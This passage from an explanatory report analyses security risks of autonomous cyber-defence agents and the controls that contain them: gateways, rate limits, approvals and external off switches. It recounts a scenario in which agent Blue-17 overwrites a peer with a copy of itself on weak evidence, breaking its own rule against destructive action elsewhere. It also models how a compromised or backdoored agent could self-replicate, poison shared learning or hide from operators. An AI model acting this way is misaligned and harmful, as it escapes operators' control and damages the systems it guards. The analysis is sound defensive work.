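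The fourth route is through agents that can copy themselves. Kott and colleagues would allow an agent to copy itself only between friendly computers, and only in exceptional, well-specified conditions. They distinguish this from a virus, which spreads without permission. That distinction holds only if the agent obeys the rule, and an attacker who controls the agent has no reason to make it do so.

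### What if Blue-17 is the compromised agent?

De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott (2019), in *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*, tell a short story about such copying, which the NATO group reprinted. Blue-17 and its peers, Blue-19 and Blue-23, each defend one device. After malware called Red-35 infects Blue-17's device, events unfold over 28 seconds:

1. Blue-17 detects suspicious activity and asks its command node for instructions. It gets no answer because the enemy is disrupting communications.
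2. At 3 seconds, it asks its two peers for advice. It has received no reply by 10 seconds, so it decides to act alone.
3. At 12 seconds, it isolates Red-35 in a decoy environment.
4. At 23 seconds, a reply arrives from Blue-23 with an invalid digital signature. Blue-17 concludes that Blue-23 may be compromised.
5. At 28 seconds, it quarantines Blue-23, then overwrites it with a copy of itself.

The invalid signature is weak grounds for destroying Blue-23. An attacker could cause it without touching Blue-23, by altering its message in transit or forging one in its name, and Blue-17 would then destroy a healthy peer. An attacker who controlled Blue-23's machine could probably use its keys to send a message with a valid signature. Blue-17 should reject the bad message and check Blue-23 by another route before treating it as hostile.

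Now suppose that Blue-17 is the compromised agent. It can accuse any peer and replace that peer with a copy of itself. Software on the receiving device authenticates the request, but an attacker who controls Blue-17's machine may hold the credentials to pass that check. Each copy can then do the same to another device. If every cycle took 28 seconds and each compromised agent overwrote one healthy peer per cycle, the number of compromised agents would double each time. Six doublings are enough to reach 64 agents, so a fleet of 50 would be compromised in under three minutes. De Lucia and colleagues chose their timings only for illustration, but the number would double each cycle whatever the timings.

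Elsewhere in the NATO design, Kott and colleagues permit an agent to take destructive actions, such as deleting software, only on the computer where it resides. In the scenario, Blue-17 breaks this rule when it overwrites an agent on another device. Enforcing the rule would stop the chain of copies, but it would also prevent Blue-17 from repairing a peer that really had been compromised.

De Lucia and colleagues discuss two limits on copying. A certain number of devices must approve each transfer, and an agent is removed automatically if it leaves its intended network. They mention the Morris worm and Stuxnet as reasons to worry about software spreading further than its makers intended. The second limit would not protect the 50 agents, because all of them are inside the network.

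A vote could protect them if the voters were independent. Suppose a transfer needs approval from three of five other agents, each with an independent 2% chance of being compromised. The chance that at least three are compromised is about 1 in 13,000. But if Blue-17 was compromised through a backdoor in a shared policy, the five voters have the same backdoor, and the attacker may be able to trigger it in all of them. Uncompromised voters can also approve a bad transfer if they rely on Blue-17's report of what happened.

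It would be safer to prevent agents from sending copies of themselves. Blue-17 could instead ask the software that manages Blue-23's device to reinstall an approved version from protected storage. A single false request would at worst cause an unnecessary reinstallation, but repeated requests could keep Blue-23 out of action. Each device would need room for the approved version, and operators would have to keep it up to date.

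### One hostile agent in a team

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, and a defensive team usually shares a reward. To measure the damage one compromised member could do, a tester can freeze the other policies and train the compromised one to minimise the team's return:

$$\min_{\pi_i'}\ J(\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_i',\ldots,\pi_n)$$

Here $\pi_1$ to $\pi_n$ are the policies of the $n$ agents, and $\pi_i'$ is the hostile policy that replaces agent $i$'s policy. This is the adversarial-policy method that Meijer used in CAGE 2, applied to a supposed ally.

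CAGE 4 would be a natural place to test how much harm a compromised blue agent could do to its teammates, because several blue agents share the defence. The experiments described earlier did not measure this. *Trident* and Rice and colleagues both tested the defenders against a more effective red agent, which caused heavy losses. Liu and colleagues planted a backdoor through another agent's legal moves, but they designed the attack mainly for two-player competitive games.

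A useful test would separate the effect of losing a defender from the harm that agent does once hostile. Suppose a team normally scores −150, but scores −260 when one agent does nothing and −700 when that agent is hostile. The missing defender accounts for 110 of the lost points, and hostile behaviour accounts for another 440. If blocking the hostile agent's messages improves the score to −400, those messages caused the loss of 300 of the 440 points, which authentication alone would not have prevented.

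Attackers can also exploit agents that share what they learn. Kott and colleagues warn that a compromised agent could pass on information that makes the others more vulnerable, and they cite work by Hitaj and colleagues in which malicious participants influenced a jointly trained model.

A single false report might be enough to mislead every agent. In the earlier example, isolating a host carries a penalty of 1 and waiting carries an average penalty of 4, so isolation is better. Suppose 50 agents each report the penalty for isolation and all adopt the mean. If 49 report 1 and a compromised agent reports 201, the mean is 5, which is higher than the penalty for waiting, so all 50 learn to wait. Capping reports at 10 would reduce the mean to 1.18. Using the median instead would keep the estimate at 1 until the attacker controlled about half of the agents. However, the median would also ignore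 an honest report from the only agent to have discovered a new danger.

### Fifty agents and a 2% risk

Suppose an organisation runs 50 agents, and each has a 2% chance of being compromised during a year. The expected loss is $50\times0.02=1$ agent, whether the compromises are independent or have a common cause. The chance of a disaster is very different:

| How the fleet is built | Chance of losing any agent | Chance of losing at least 20 | Chance of losing all 50 |
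|---|---|---|---|
| 50 independent agents | 64% | Negligible | Negligible |
| One shared policy | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Five independent builds of ten agents | 9.6% | 0.4% | About 1 in 300 million |

The calculation for one shared policy assumes that any compromise affects every copy. The calculation for five builds assumes that a compromise affects all ten agents in a build and none outside it. The chance of losing at least one build is $1-0.98^5$, or 9.6%, and the chance of losing all five is $0.02^5$.

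Dividing the fleet therefore makes some loss more likely and total loss much less likely. This helps if the organisation can keep running after losing ten agents, but it makes things worse if a single compromised agent can reach the most important server, because the chance of losing at least one agent rises from 2% to almost 10%, or to 64% with 50 independent agents. Diversity needs to be combined with limits that stop one agent from harming systems outside its own area.

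The figure of 1 in 300 million also depends on the five builds being independent. Suppose all five teams train in the same simulator, and there is a 0.5% chance that it contains a backdoor affecting every build. Even if the total risk to each agent remains 2%, the chance of losing the whole fleet rises to about 1 in 200. Training the policies with different random seeds does not make them independent if they share the same software.

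### Which controls survive a takeover

Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2021) argue in *Autonomous Cyber Defense Introduces Risk* that autonomous defence is essential where people cannot respond quickly or widely enough. They also warn that an agent's actions may cause unintended harm, including safety and security failures. To manage this risk, they focus on how developers train and constrain the agent and what feedback its algorithm receives.

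In CAGE 2, training would include the choice of red agents, and feedback would include the penalty for Restore. A constraint might forbid the agent from restoring two servers at once. All three can reduce mistakes by an agent that is working as intended, but they are not equally useful after a takeover. An attacker who replaces the policy discards what the original learned from training and feedback. A constraint inside the agent's program still applies to the new policy, but an attacker with root on the machine can remove it. Only a constraint that another system enforces survives both kinds of takeover.

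Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, doubts that people can compensate by intervening during an attack. He compares the agent to a self-driving car whose passenger grabs the wheel to avoid a pedestrian. The passenger is probably out of practice, and a person intervening in cyber defence is even less likely to succeed because events move faster and there is more data. He proposes that supervisors instead watch the agent's behaviour and deliberately change its goals, criteria and constraints.

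His argument is strong against having people try to outperform an uncompromised agent second by second. It is weaker once the agent may be compromised, because a supervisor who changes its goals must rely on the agent to adopt the new ones. Stopping the agent also takes less skill than steering it. The measures below therefore set most limits before an attack and leave people a few simple decisions during one.

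### Limiting what an agent may do

Least privilege means giving each agent only the access its job requires. An agent that protects the user subnet in CAGE 2 does not need permission to reset the operational server. Without that permission, an attacker who takes over the agent cannot use its credentials to disrupt the factory directly. However, least privilege slows the response when an intrusion crosses a boundary, because one agent has to hand over to another.

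In August 2026, the NCSC advised organisations to give every AI agent its own identity and, where possible, short-lived credentials. It also advised against relying only on safeguards built into a model or agent framework, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports. Separate identities let operators block one agent without disabling the others, and short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use stolen ones.

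Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* describes guidance from agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The agencies wrote it for agents based on language models, and recommend ideally using these only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That recommendation doesn't suit a network defender that can reset servers, because its work is risky and sensitive. The agencies also advise putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency and checking each action at a central decision point, and this advice still applies.

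For a CAGE-style defender, that point could be a small gateway on a separate machine. The agent would have no direct access to the servers. To restore one, it would send a request to the gateway, which would check the rules before passing on the command. This adds a short delay to every action and makes the gateway a valuable target, but the gateway's rules can be much simpler than the agent's policy and easier for people to inspect.

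The gateway can also limit how many hosts an agent isolates per hour. On a network of 500 hosts, a hostile agent that isolated one every second would disconnect them all in just over eight minutes. With a limit of five per hour, it could isolate at most five if operators stopped it after half an hour. But 50 hostile agents with separate limits could still isolate 250 hosts in an hour, so the fleet also needs a combined limit, perhaps 20 per hour.

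That limit would hamper a sound defence against fast-spreading malware. If 40 hosts needed isolating within an hour, half of them would have to wait. An intruder could also fake signs of infection on 20 unimportant machines to use up the allowance before attacking a server. Operators can reserve part of the allowance for critical systems and let a person raise the limit, but an attacker could try to exploit either exception.

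A limit on isolations does not help when an agent fails to respond to an intruder. In that case, operators need the separate alarm and fallback rule described earlier, and the fallback has to run somewhere the compromised agent cannot reach.

### When to wait for approval

Some actions are hard to undo. Operators can reconnect an isolated host in moments, but resetting a server may erase data that has no backup. Requiring a person to approve such actions reduces the harm from bad commands but adds harmful delay.

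Let $q$ be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, $H$ the harm it would then cause, and $D$ the harm from delaying a correct action. If the reviewer always decides correctly, approval is worthwhile when

$$qH>(1-q)D$$

If each step takes 30 seconds, as in the KTH plant, and approval takes five minutes, the defender waits ten steps. In CAGE 2, an intruder who is already disrupting the operational server could make the defender lose 100 points in that time for Impact alone. If the agent is right 90% of the time, approval is worthwhile only if the defender would lose more than 900 points from a wrong reset. CAGE 2 deducts 1 point for Restore, so waiting makes no sense there. Waiting might make sense for a real server with irreplaceable data.

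A takeover changes this calculation because the attacker chooses the actions, and $q$ may be close to 1. An organisation may therefore require approval for an irreversible action even when its agent's test results would justify acting at once. It can let the agent isolate the server immediately but require a person to approve erasing it. Isolation contains the intruder but causes a temporary outage.

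Even isolating a system can be risky, because it may cut off a service nobody knew about. ITPro gives two of Chismon's examples of research that could help. One would use AI to analyse traffic logs and find every way clients connect to a system. The other would examine the system's software to find every network connection it could make. With either result, a team could approve some isolations in advance instead of judging each one during an attack.

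### Staged releases and separate builds

In a staged release, a team updates a few agents first and waits before updating the rest. Suppose a team updates five of its 50 agents, and a faulty update has a 10% chance of causing a visible failure on each updated agent each day. If failures are independent, the chance of seeing at least one is 41% after one day and 79% after three. While the team waits, the other 45 agents stay on the old version and keep any weakness the update was meant to remove.

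A staged release limits the number of agents an attacker can take over on the first day, but the attacker can wait for the release to finish. Waiting between stages will not reveal a backdoor if its trigger never appears. Teams should keep the previous approved version available so that they can reverse an update quickly, and they should keep the update signing key where no agent can use it.

Separate builds offer more protection against a backdoor but take more work. Each of the five builds in the fleet example needs its own training process and tests. Repeating the 300-episode test from the previous section for each build would take 1,500 episodes, and more staff would have to understand how the different agents behave. If the budget covers only one thorough test, the five builds would be poorly tested, which could raise each agent's risk above 2% and cancel some of the benefit.

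### Authenticated messages

A valid signature shows that a message came from someone with the sender's key and that nobody altered it on the way. This stops an outsider from impersonating Blue-23, but not an attacker who controls Blue-23's machine. Agents should therefore treat a signed warning as a reason to check their own sensors, not as an order to isolate a system. Checking takes time, though, and other agents' sensors may not detect a stealthy intruder.

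If all 50 agents use the same key, an attacker who steals it from one can impersonate any of them. Giving each pair of agents its own key prevents this, but each agent then has to store 49 keys.

For devices with little computing power, Kott and colleagues mention a scheme that saves effort in distributing keys but exposes more links with each captured device. Each device receives a random selection of keys from a large pool. With 50 keys each from a pool of 1,000, two devices have about a 93% chance of sharing at least one. An attacker who captures one device obtains 5% of the pool. An attacker who captures ten obtains about 40% of it, and so has about a 40% chance of holding the key that protects a given link between two other devices.

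Remote attestation lets one device check another's software as well as its identity. A protected chip records fingerprints of the software as the device starts, and a second device compares them with approved values. Kott and colleagues point out that this measures the software only at startup, so it misses attacks on a running agent. It would also accept a file that already contained a backdoor when the team approved it.

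### An off switch outside the agent's reach

Operators need a way to stop an agent without its cooperation. Kott suggests that a defensive agent might enter a fail-safe mode, or even destroy itself, in exceptional cases. This is useful if the agent recognises its own malfunction, but an agent running a hostile policy would do neither. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" and halt an AI agent immediately.

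Operators could cut off a CAGE-style agent in a data centre by cancelling its credentials and having the gateway reject its commands. The agent might keep running, but it could no longer act on the network. Operators would also need a log of the agent's past changes, kept on another machine, because its firewall rules and isolations remain in force after it stops.

An AICA-style agent is harder to stop because it defends the computer it runs on and has to keep working when communications fail, so cutting its network connection would leave it active. De Lucia and colleagues would place the agent outside the operating system it protects so that malware cannot deceive or disable it. An off switch would have to sit at a lower level than the agent, such as in the hardware or in the software that manages the agent's container.

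To stay hidden from malware, Blue-17 splits its messages into small pieces, sends them by different routes and disguises them as ordinary traffic. The same stealth would help a compromised agent hide from its own operators, making it harder to contain.

One solution is to make the agent's authority expire unless a trusted controller renews it. If the authority lasts ten minutes, operators can stop a compromised agent within ten minutes by refusing renewal, even when they cannot reach the agent. But an attacker who jams the radio for ten minutes also disables every uncompromised agent. A longer period makes jamming less effective but gives a compromised agent more time to act. It may be better to let the agent continue taking reversible actions on its own computer after its authority expires, but remove its right to erase data or command other machines. Hardware or software outside the agent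 has to enforce this change.

Someone must also have the authority to use the switch. The NCSC advises organisations to decide before deployment who approves an agent's access, who monitors it and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. If staff have to meet before stopping the agent, the limits on isolations and irreversible actions must contain the damage in the meantime.

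Switching off a defending agent also helps any intruder it was holding back, and an attacker might provoke false alarms to persuade operators to shut it down. Operators should test a replacement in advance, such as a simple rule or an agent from a separate build, and measure how long the handover takes.
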